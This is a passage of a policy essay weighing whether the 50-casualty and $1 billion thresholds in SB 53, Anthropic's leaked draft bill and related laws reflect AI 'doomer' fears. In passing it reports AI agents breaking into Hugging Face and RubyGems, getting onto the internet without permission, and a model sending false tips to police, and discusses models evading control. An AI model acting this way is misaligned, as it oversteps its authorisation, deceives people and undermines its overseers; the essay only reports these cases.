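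The drafting history doesn't fit this argument very well. SB 1047, the main target of the doomer charge in 2024, had no separate clause on evading control, while SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed, has one. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely is better evidence of a fear of runaway machines than its thresholds are, and Lemley did point to this "off switch". But an off switch also has more ordinary uses, such as stopping a model that criminals have found a way to misuse.

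The clause also assumes much less than the films do. A model does not have to be conscious or want anything to carry on after its operator has told it to stop. Even Wimbish and Dayen, who think the panic is bad for policy, mention reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked two software services, RubyGems and Hugging Face. Whether an incident of that kind could grow to 51 casualties is a separate question, but after such reports a legislator can want a law to mention loss of control without expecting an apocalypse, so the clause is weaker evidence of a doomer outlook now than it was in 2024.

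### Harm on a scale nobody has seen

Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. The paper she cited in a footnote is about openly released models, a narrower subject than her claim, but she was right that no AI system had caused a disaster of this size. The figures also support her argument, because there was no record of AI disasters to consult when California cut its casualty figure from more than 100 to more than 50 in the summer of 2025, or when New York gave up its own figure of 100 to match. A critic can fairly suspect that 50 is just the number the negotiators settled on.

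That would make the figure arbitrary, but not necessarily alarmist. It isn't clear whether fear would raise or lower it. Someone who expected extinction might set it at a million deaths, to keep attention on the worst cases, or at one, to catch every early warning.

Lofgren wrote less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, so there had been little time for a disaster to happen. If a disaster above the threshold had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in two years would still be about 90 percent. Two years without one is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

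Newsom and Lofgren both asked for empirical evidence, though they may have meant different things. Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's abilities, a forecast based on how fast they were improving. Researchers can produce one before anyone is hurt. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data. If she meant data on mass casualties, no legislature could act until the casualties had occurred.

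Elsewhere in her letter, she made the better argument that developers had no standardized tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. This was a problem even for people who took the danger seriously, because SB 1047 would have penalized a developer who judged it carelessly.

### Deepfakes, bias and jobs

In August 2024 a group of California's members of Congress criticized SB 1047 for focusing on the most extreme harms imaginable and neglecting deepfakes and disinformation, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024). Lofgren's list of neglected harms also included discrimination, environmental damage and lost jobs. Li was most alarmed that the bill did not address bias and deepfakes. These harms already have victims, while the victims of an AI catastrophe are so far hypothetical, and legislatures have limited time. Politicians who have voted for a law on catastrophes may also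 feel that they have dealt with AI.

Goldman reported that Wiener answered, "You can't do everything in one bill", and California's record supports him. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. A year later, SB 53 was one of four AI bills the state adopted in less than a month, according to *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*. Counting statutes is a crude test, because a state can pass a law on deepfakes and spend nothing on enforcing it. But if bills about catastrophes were crowding out others, critics should be able to name a bill that failed for this reason, and neither Lofgren nor Li did.

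Even if the crowding out is real, it doesn't make the bill a doomer bill, because people who expect the same future can disagree about priorities. A legislator could believe that AI might well help someone start a pandemic and still want to protect deepfake victims first.

### Laws that already exist

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or biological weapons, or to carry out large cyberattacks. Another law aimed at AI, the firm said, would bring "little marginal benefit". Wimbish and Dayen, from the other side of politics, headed their 2026 article with a similar question: "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" If existing law already forbids all the harms the bill lists, fear seems the most likely reason for listing them again.

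Ng made a version of this argument by comparing AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, and that legislators should likewise regulate what people do with AI rather than the general technology.

But criminal law acts on the attacker, mostly after the attack. Someone planning mass murder has already decided to break the law, while the developer may be able to refuse him help beforehand. A blogger who supported the bill made the point about terrorists in Astral Codex Ten: "Are we sure al-Qaeda will comply with California regulations?" Ng's comparison also omits that an AI model, unlike a motor, may be able to explain how to build the rest of the bomb.

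Andreessen Horowitz weakened its own case a few pages later. To show that SB 1047 would create new liability, the firm argued that developers have limited liability under existing law because their contracts with users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. If so, current law covers the attacker much better than it covers the developer, and the bill would have added to existing law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view, that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary injury law and SB 1047 mostly clarified what that care meant.

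Each side is probably right about different victims. A stranger poisoned by a nerve agent has no contract with the company whose model helped make it, and could try to sue for negligence. A business that loses money after using the model may have waived that right in its contract. Existing law therefore seems to deal better with the casualties covered by the threshold than with the billion dollars in losses.

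The argument from existing law is weakest for loss of control, the route to catastrophe that critics find most fanciful. If a model does the damage after escaping its operator, there may be no person who meant any harm, and so nobody to prosecute for the attack.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought federal law should address national security risks, such as the spread of these weapons. In making that argument, OpenAI accepted that the risk is real enough to need a law.

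### What SB 53 left standing

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of care, its ban on releasing dangerous models and its shutdown requirement, which removed most of the objections about cost and liability. Li had feared that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse, and that a "kill switch" would ruin open-source AI, in which companies publish models for anyone to download and change. The second fear was already doubtful when she wrote. Brookings explains that a June 2024 amendment had limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, though the wording stayed ambiguous until the final amendments. SB 53 raises neither problem. A law like it would require Ng's motor maker to publish a plan for dealing with the risk of bombs, but would not make the company pay for a bomb that somebody else built.

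Lofgren's point about missing tests is also much weaker now, because each large developer chooses its own tests and thresholds for concern. The California State Senate presented SB 53 as turning voluntary promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Meta, Google and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. If even they had already promised safety testing, it is hard to argue that only a doomer could want a similar requirement in law.

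The objections to the bill's outlook, by contrast, still apply to SB 53. Its figures are still not based on any record of AI disasters, its definition still leaves out deepfakes and bias, and a separate clause now covers models that evade control. State legislators are also still making rules about national security, though the FRONTIER Act would largely resolve that objection.

Newsom's central objection in his veto message was that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Yet he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power. Astral Codex Ten had doubted that anybody really held this objection. Newsom's signature lends that doubt some support, although a crude test of size matters less when the duties are light.

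Newsom accepted a definition based on catastrophe once the duties attached to it were mild. Critics of the FRONTIER Act have more to complain about, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model under much the same definition.

### The people behind the definition

Chau's account of SB 1047's origins is largely accurate, and supporters have confirmed much of it. Astral Codex Ten says the bill was an attempt to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes" and that many of its specifics came from its three co-sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety. The blogger even calls his own side "AI doomers." Goldman reported that the center's money came from Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism.

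Not everyone involved shared this outlook. Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, was a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster. Astral Codex Ten says the group "isn't part of our conspiracy". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, apparently more out of concern about AI copying its members' voices. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* adds that Wiener revised the bill extensively after consulting nearly every faction of the AI community.

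SB 53 followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had proposed Li should lead. Fortune (2024) described Li as a vocal opponent of SB 1047. If a law takes its character from the people behind it, SB 53 reflects the views of both a nonprofit focused on extinction risk and a leading critic of that nonprofit's bill, though its definition looks more like Wiener's earlier work than what Li had asked for.

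In 2026 critics read the motives in two incompatible ways. Wimbish and Dayen report that Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent, and Anthropic was soon lobbying for a bill with the familiar threshold. That fits Chau's theory of sincere believers. But Wimbish and Dayen also suggest that AI companies may really be talking about a slowdown because they are burning through money so fast, and Stauffer raises the possibility of a publicity stunt. A critic who thinks the warnings are insincere can't also cite them as proof that a bill's backers expect doom.

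### From motive to text

Suppose a critic thinks, before reading a bill, that there is a 1 in 5 chance its drafters expect an AI apocalypse. Suppose such drafters would write a definition like SB 53's 80 percent of the time, and drafters who only want to prevent large attacks and accidents would do so 40 percent of the time. After reading the definition, the critic should raise the estimate to 1 in 3. The percentages are invented, but a definition that both kinds of drafter might easily write is weak evidence of which kind wrote it. Chau had better evidence in the funding and the supporters' own statements.

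Even certainty about a bill's drafters would not change the duties it imposes. If someone with no interest in AI had written SB 53's definition, every large developer would still have to publish the same plan. Brookings accordingly urged Newsom to decide based on SB 1047's text and likely consequences.

Motive can still matter, because courts sometimes look at a law's history when its words are ambiguous. SB 53 doesn't explain what counts as "evading" control, so a judge who believed the legislature feared runaway AI might read the word broadly. But the judge would look first to the legislature's own findings, which do not mention extinction, and a donor's private beliefs should count for very little beside those findings.

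Motive also matters in deciding whom to believe. A legislator who can't judge the danger herself has to rely on other people's estimates, and she is entitled to ask who paid for them. She should ask the same of the opponents. Andreessen Horowitz had investments in nearly 100 AI companies when it told Wiener his bill would do no good. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". That is also an argument from motive, and it is no better than Chau's.

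The most serious reason to care about motive is that a bill may be only a first step. People who want to stop the development of advanced AI could accept a modest disclosure law now and seek stricter ones later, in which case the current text isn't enough to judge the bill by. The evidence so far is mixed. California and New York both replaced heavy duties with lighter ones, but Illinois then added yearly audits, and the FRONTIER Act would add emergency suspensions. Opponents can fight each new duty when someone proposes it, but by then the definition of catastrophic harm will be familiar from several earlier laws, and they may find it hard to persuade anyone that it is extreme.

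## The case that the thresholds are ordinary drafting for rare, large losses

Defenders see the same figures as a limit on the law. A legislator who wanted the state to control AI generally would set a low threshold or none, so that the state could act on almost any injury. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion leaves nearly all the harm that AI does today to the courts and other statutes. On this reading, "catastrophic" describes which losses the law covers, as it does in insurance, and not how likely the drafters think a catastrophe is.

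### What a high threshold leaves out

SB 53 would exclude some harms even if its damage threshold were one dollar. It covers only harm caused in the ways it lists, and those don't include a chatbot inventing a bribery charge against a mayor or a hiring model rejecting everyone over 50.

Fraud is a closer case. California law treats taking money by false pretenses as theft, one of the four crimes in the clause on unsupervised conduct. A model left alone to run romance scams might therefore fit the clause, and if it took $80,000 from a widower, only the size of the loss would exclude the case. The thresholds also exclude small accidents, such as a model-run warehouse robot that ignores an order to stop and breaks a worker's leg.

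Defenders also have a reason to treat large losses separately, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Ordinary negligence law copes fairly well with frequent harms, because courts see many cases, insurers can price the risk, and a careless company pays for what it does. The blogger Zvi argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer whose carelessness led to a critical harm would also already face a lawsuit and was "probably going to lose big". But the damages could exceed the developer's assets. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The total expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected bill is at most $5 million. If it thinks only about lawsuits, it has no reason to spend more than that on prevention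 each year.

This argument is weaker near the threshold. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for a $1 billion disaster in full, so negligence law would give it roughly the right incentive, provided the victims could prove their case. For a company that size, the judgment-proof problem would justify a higher threshold.

Zvi also argued for legislating early because, if a frontier model caused a disaster with no regulation in place, legislators would hurriedly pass a law that opponents of SB 1047 would like much less. That seems plausible, but it helps the defense only if a modest early law would make the later one milder, and legislators might pass a harsh law after a disaster anyway.

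### Fifty casualties and a billion dollars in other disasters

Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events than the bills do. Property Claim Services, which keeps the American insurance industry's list of catastrophes, generally adds an event once it causes $25 million in insured property losses and affects many policyholders and insurers. SB 53's dollar threshold is 40 times as high. The reinsurer Swiss Re has long included a disaster in its yearly count if it leaves at least 20 people dead or missing, or at least 50 injured.

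An insurer, however, loses little by adding one more storm to its list of catastrophes, whereas a statute attaches duties and penalties to its definition. The insurers' cut-offs are good evidence that "catastrophe" need not mean an apocalypse, but they don't establish where a legislature should set its threshold.

Weather disasters often reach the dollar figure. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and climate agency, counted 403 between 1980 and 2024 that each cost the United States at least $1 billion, including 27 in 2024. NOAA adjusts old losses for inflation and includes some lost business along with wrecked buildings, so its $1 billion mark is easier to reach than SB 53's, but a hailstorm can still cause enough damage to reach SB 53's figure.

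Accidents with more than 50 casualties are rarer in the United States, but they do happen. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people. An apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in 2021 and killed 98. SB 53's casualty figure also includes serious injuries. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, 13 people died and 145 were injured, which would pass that figure if at least 38 of the injuries were serious.

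Emergency planners think about harm on the scale of these figures every year. The comparisons are therefore evidence against one version of the doomer charge, that only a believer in apocalypse would consider it.

### Lost income and damaged property

Cyberattacks and software failures are a closer comparison, because software caused the damage. Four recent incidents cost more than $1 billion each, but most of the losses were lost income, which probably doesn't count toward SB 53's threshold.

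NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and destroyed data at companies around the world, comes closest to meeting the definition. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. The drug maker Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, for interrupted production as well as ruined computers. The insurers invoked an exclusion for warlike acts because Western governments blamed the Russian military, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. Property policies that cover erased data support reading "intangible" property in SB 53 to include such data. If a court accepted that reading and treated the whole outbreak as one incident, NotPetya would probably exceed $1 billion in property damage.

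In February 2024, a ransomware gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion. The ransom, reportedly $22 million, was a loss of property. Most of the rest was the cost of responding to the attack and business lost while systems were down, and a court might count little of it toward a bill's damage threshold.

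In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. The computers worked again once technicians removed the faulty file, so there was almost no property damage. The outage was also an accident that would fit none of the listed routes, even if a frontier model had written the update.

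A cyberattack in 2025 stopped Jaguar Land Rover's production for more than a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body set up with the insurance industry's support, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) across some 5,000 organizations. Most of that came from lost production. A five-week shutdown may bankrupt a parts supplier even if none of its equipment is damaged.

These totals are evidence against any critic who thinks software can't do a billion dollars of harm, but defenders are wrong if they cite them as though each event would have met the definition. Only NotPetya has a good chance of passing the dollar threshold on property damage. People also directed all three attacks, which puts them outside California's clause on unsupervised conduct. This supports the claim that the definition is narrow but weakens the claim that such events are common.

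### Higher thresholds in company policies

AI companies had published their own plans for severe risks before the legislatures acted, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these plans as a foundation for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so a legislator who copied the idea was following standard industry practice.

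Companies that specify the size of the harm set it much higher than the statutes do. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if that means only 2,000 people or $200 billion, the casualty figure is 40 times SB 53's and the dollar figure is 200 times SB 53's. OpenAI says a high bar gives the worst risks the attention they deserve, while other safeguards deal with lesser harms. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the basis of its approach.

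Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, goes further and uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For one class of novel chemical and biological weapons, it refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. A footnote distinguishes this meaning from the one in SB 53, which the company addresses in other documents. Anthropic therefore uses one definition for the disasters it fears most and a much lower one for the law, and it put the lower one in its draft federal bill. A company openly worried about extinction would hardly need a separate definition if the statutory one were a disguised statement about extinction.

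Google starts from a model's abilities rather than a casualty figure. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outline of the April 2026 version, describes "Critical Capability Levels", the abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further precautions. The categories include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

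OpenAI also uses levels of ability to apply the statutory figures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document for California and the European Union, repeats SB 53's thresholds of $1 billion in damage and 50 people harmed, but mentions only deaths where the statute also includes serious injuries. The framework then sorts models into tiers by what they can do. For chemical and biological weapons, a model in the lowest tier offers little beyond what a search engine does. A model in the middle tier gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and one in the top tier can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Testers don't estimate expected deaths, so a model that could teach a novice to spread a known pathogen would be in the middle tier whether the statute's figure was 50 or 5,000. For biological weapons, the exact figure may therefore matter much less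 than either side supposes. It probably matters more for cyberattacks, where losses range from small to very large.

Critics can fairly reply that several of these companies employ people who expect AI to be extremely dangerous, so a law based on the companies' policies may reflect those employees' worries. But the legislatures set their figures far below OpenAI's.

The company policies also show why a legislature might want its own definition. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July, less than five months after the first. One revision changed the threshold for novel weapons. Each change may have been an improvement, but a company can change a voluntary threshold at any time, while changing the one in SB 53 requires a vote of the legislature.

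### The Sanders bill

Bills with catastrophic-harm thresholds look quite different from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which does rest on fear of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across most kinds of thinking. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. In his office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders wrote that "the future of humanity" could not be left to a handful of companies. He also cited recent events, including the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet without permission in July.

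The bill bans systems based on what they can do. The first of its two definitions changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. In the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), it covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. As introduced, it covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary contains no casualty figure or sum of money, and on the sponsors' premises it needs neither, because they want to stop such a system before it hurts anyone.

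| | SB 53 | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system a concern | A foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, by a listed route | Superhuman ability, or the ability to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 or more, for the pause |
| Main duty | Publish a plan and follow it | Never build superintelligence; pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules |
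| Heaviest penalty | $1 million per violation | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

After the pause, Stan reports, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and they would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes supporters of the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Critics attribute this belief to doomers, and the bill is consistent with it.

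Gary Marcus defended SB 1047 against its critics in 2024, but he opposed the Sanders-Casar bill on the day it was announced (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but he thinks a permanent ban goes too far. His position would be hard to explain if the two bills expressed the same outlook.

The contrast is limited because a drafter who privately expects extinction might still choose a modest bill that can pass, and Fortune considers the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But the Sanders bill does show that by September 2026 politicians could write about the end of humanity in a bill and defend it in public. The suspicion that drafters had to hide that fear behind lower thresholds is therefore less convincing for 2026 bills than for SB 1047.

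### How much a billion-dollar loss justifies spending

Defenders of the thresholds often use insurance logic. A law is worth its cost when p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the yearly probability of the loss without the law, r is the share of that probability the law removes, L is the size of the loss, and C is the law's yearly cost. The break-even probability is therefore C ÷ (r × L).

For a loss of exactly $1 billion, this gives:

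| Yearly cost of the law | Break-even probability if it prevents every such loss | If it prevents one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| $100 million | 1 in 10 | A certainty |

The costs are invented totals for the whole industry. If seven companies each spent $2 million a year on plans, reports and lawyers, the total would be $14 million. The right-hand column may well be more realistic for a disclosure law, because publishing a plan doesn't by itself stop anyone from making a weapon.

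The same calculation works for deaths if we put a dollar value on them, as US agencies do when they weigh safety rules. The Department of Transportation has recently valued a prevented death at a little over $13 million, which makes 51 deaths worth roughly $700 million. So the two halves of the threshold are about the same size, at least when all the casualties are deaths.

Suppose a law costs $10 million a year and would prevent half of all billion-dollar losses. It breaks even if the chance of such a loss is 1 in 50 each year. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10 expects the law to prevent $50 million in losses a year and thinks it a bargain. Someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 expects the law to prevent $5,000 a year and thinks it absurd. They agree about the size of the loss and the law's cost and effect, but disagree about the probability, which the statute doesn't give. Both sides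 quote the $1 billion figure, but to settle the disagreement they need evidence about how likely the harm is, and much of that evidence concerns what current models can do.

Because the threshold is only a minimum, the average loss above it could be much larger than $1 billion. How much larger depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow:

- If disasters ten times as large are 32 times as rare, the average loss above the threshold is about $3 billion. Disasters over $100 billion account for only a tenth of the total expected loss.
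- If disasters ten times as large are only 12.6 times as rare, the average is about $11 billion, and disasters over $100 billion account for 63 percent.

Both cases assume that the pattern continues without an upper limit, and there is no record of AI disasters to help choose between them. The second makes the law look much better value, but a defender who relies on it is arguing mostly from enormous disasters, which is close to what the critics suspected. A defender who wants to avoid this should show that the law is worth having for losses of a few billion dollars.

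### Plausible figures and implausible routes

The comparisons with storms, plane crashes and NotPetya show that losses of this size occur, but not that a frontier model is likely to cause one by a listed route. An ordinary damage threshold doesn't make a statute sensible if the harm is implausible. A statute against sorcery would be foolish even if it applied only to spells that do more than $1 billion of damage. Mark Lemley's doubts about rogue AI, for instance, are about the route, so evidence that hurricanes cause losses this large doesn't answer them.

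The software cases support the thresholds slightly better than the weather disasters do, because they show that code alone can cause more than $1 billion of harm in a few days. For cyberattacks, the only doubt is whether a model could cause such harm unsupervised. The comparisons help much less with biological weapons or evasion of control, so defenders of the thresholds need separate evidence for each route to harm.

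Opponents can also accept that a law is narrow and still object to the burden it imposes. SB 53 covers perhaps eight companies, but those companies serve hundreds of millions of people, and a delay at one of them delays everyone who builds on its models. The burden of a disclosure law is probably modest. OpenAI wrote one document to satisfy both California and the European Union, and it already had most of the procedures the document describes. Some duplication remains, since both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their own policies separate from their compliance documents.

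Some predictions about the costs of SB 1047 came from misreading the bill. According to Brookings, critics claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could end in catastrophe. The bill at that time required "reasonable assurance", which under its text did not mean certainty.

The calculation changes if a law imposes heavier duties than paperwork. Suppose a model brings its users $30 billion in benefits a year, and the Secretary of Commerce suspends it for 90 days under the FRONTIER Act because of a risk that turns out not to exist. If users had no substitute, they would lose about $7.4 billion, more than seven times the threshold for a catastrophe. Even a 1 percent chance each year of such a mistake involving a single company would add $74 million to the law's expected annual cost, far more than the paperwork is likely to cost.

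## The case that the thresholds are set too high

Some people who want AI regulated think 50 casualties or $1 billion is far too much harm to tolerate. Their complaint reached a wide audience after October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft used the same figures as California's SB 53, but to set when the government could stop a model rather than which risks a company must assess and write about.

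### Anthropic's draft bill

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above one of the two figures. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

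The process would normally start with an outside evaluator, whom the company could pay as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours would start when the assessment ended, which could be long after the danger first appeared. Commerce would then have to petition a federal court, and no other federal agency could suspend the model under the bill.

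Anthropic had already published these ideas in June as its Advanced AI Framework. The Next Web's headline then was *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and TechSpot's in October was *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Both are fair descriptions. A law that lets the government block models above some level of danger also requires it to leave other models alone, and whether the law adds to the government's power depends on what the government could do before.

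### Objections to the number

Annia Ciezadlo wrote on X that under the bill Anthropic could kill 49 people and steal up to a billion dollars before anyone could legally stop it. The correct number of deaths is 50, because the threshold is more than 50. Her post had 25,500 likes when Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, reproduced it and called the bill "a bad joke". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, made the threshold sound even higher. The headline referred to models "poised to kill" more than 50 people but omitted the serious injuries and monetary losses that the threshold also covers.

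The joke is unfair because the figures measure the harm a model is expected to do, so Commerce would not have to wait for any casualties, and because the draft would not make it lawful to kill 49 people. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold "does not absolve companies of liability" and that the draft kept state common law on liability. But Ciezadlo has a point, since Commerce could not use the bill to have a model suspended if it expected the model to injure 40 people next week.

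Merchant's better argument draws on incidents that had already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model sent false tips to the Philadelphia police. Nobody has reported damage near $1 billion or mass casualties from any such incident. Merchant concludes that the government could not have intervened in any of them, even though some of the acts were felonies. He is surely right about the police tips, but he may be wrong about Hugging Face, because Commerce could have argued that agents able to break into one company might do far more damage at the next. That case would have been hard to win, since Commerce would also have had to show that the larger attack was imminent.

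The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended SB 1047, thinks the complaints about the number are valid and were equally valid before. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he describes the thresholds as a compromise between worried people, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. Anyone who proposed a lower figure used to face nightmare scenarios about what might then count. The Hugging Face break-in changed that by giving advocates a real case to discuss. Cimino more or less conceded the point, saying that the figures came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

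How much a lower threshold would help depends on how a model might cause harm. Suppose testers find that a model could teach a novice to spread a pathogen, and they estimate a 1 percent chance each year that someone will use it to kill 20,000 people. That is 400 times the casualty threshold, so cutting the threshold from 50 to 5 would change nothing. Commerce's difficulty would be showing that the harm was "imminent". A lower dollar threshold would matter much more for a model likely to carry out $200 million cyberattacks, which fall below the current threshold however often they happen, unless a court treats them as one incident.

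### Objections to the court procedure

AI policy specialists mostly criticized other parts of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

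Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047. He objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Suppose a model brings its users $30 billion in benefits a year, or about $82 million a day, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that it causes a $100 billion disaster. Leaving it on costs $100 million a day in expected damage, which exceeds the benefits, so the judge should block it. A judge who weighed only the harm of the order would count the $82 million a day in lost benefits and ignore the expected damage. The omission might matter less in practice, because Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk, and a judge who accepted that proof would be unlikely to ignore it when weighing the order.

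Mowshowitz wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Cimino had compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent chemical or workplace risks. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He added that even in a workplace emergency, officials can get a temporary restraining order without giving notice. He also argued that the government can already force a model offline in practice. It had done so with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, very badly in his view, and he would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

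Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the role of the courts in a post on X in early December, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reprints in Chinese translation. He argued that an agency with arbitrary power over releases never has to follow a disciplined process and may end up approving too much. An agency that must explain its decisions to a court tends to be more rigorous, he said, so a rule with court review may be stricter in practice even though it sounds more lenient.

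That is plausible, but Amodei gave no example, and it doesn't fully answer the objection. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, and a court could eventually review it. The choice is whether the court rules before or after a model goes offline. Waiting for a ruling could be disastrous if the danger is real, but if it isn't, taking the model offline first means a company loses weeks of business because of an official's mistake or grudge.

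Anthropic had reason to worry about officials with grudges. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was fighting the designation in court. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. He means this as a criticism, but a company can fear abuse of a power for selfish reasons and still be right that it might happen. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic put its business first, says he also takes the danger of abuse seriously.

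### Evaluators and state law

Under the draft, evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license the assessors of the largest developers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Barring fees that depend on the findings does not prevent this, because an evaluator still wants the company to hire it again next year. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company, which makes a lenient evaluator more dangerous.

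Commerce could not fix the problem later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim says it went further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. If the clause covered only catastrophic risk, a state court might still suspend a model expected to injure 30 people, but not one expected to injure 300.

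Anthropic conceded most on state law. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. After the leak, Cimino called the draft's wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. Amodei later wrote that the clause was too broad and admitted that he had not read the draft. He described it as a quick attempt to put the June framework into legal language and said Anthropic should not have packaged it to look like a complete bill. He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

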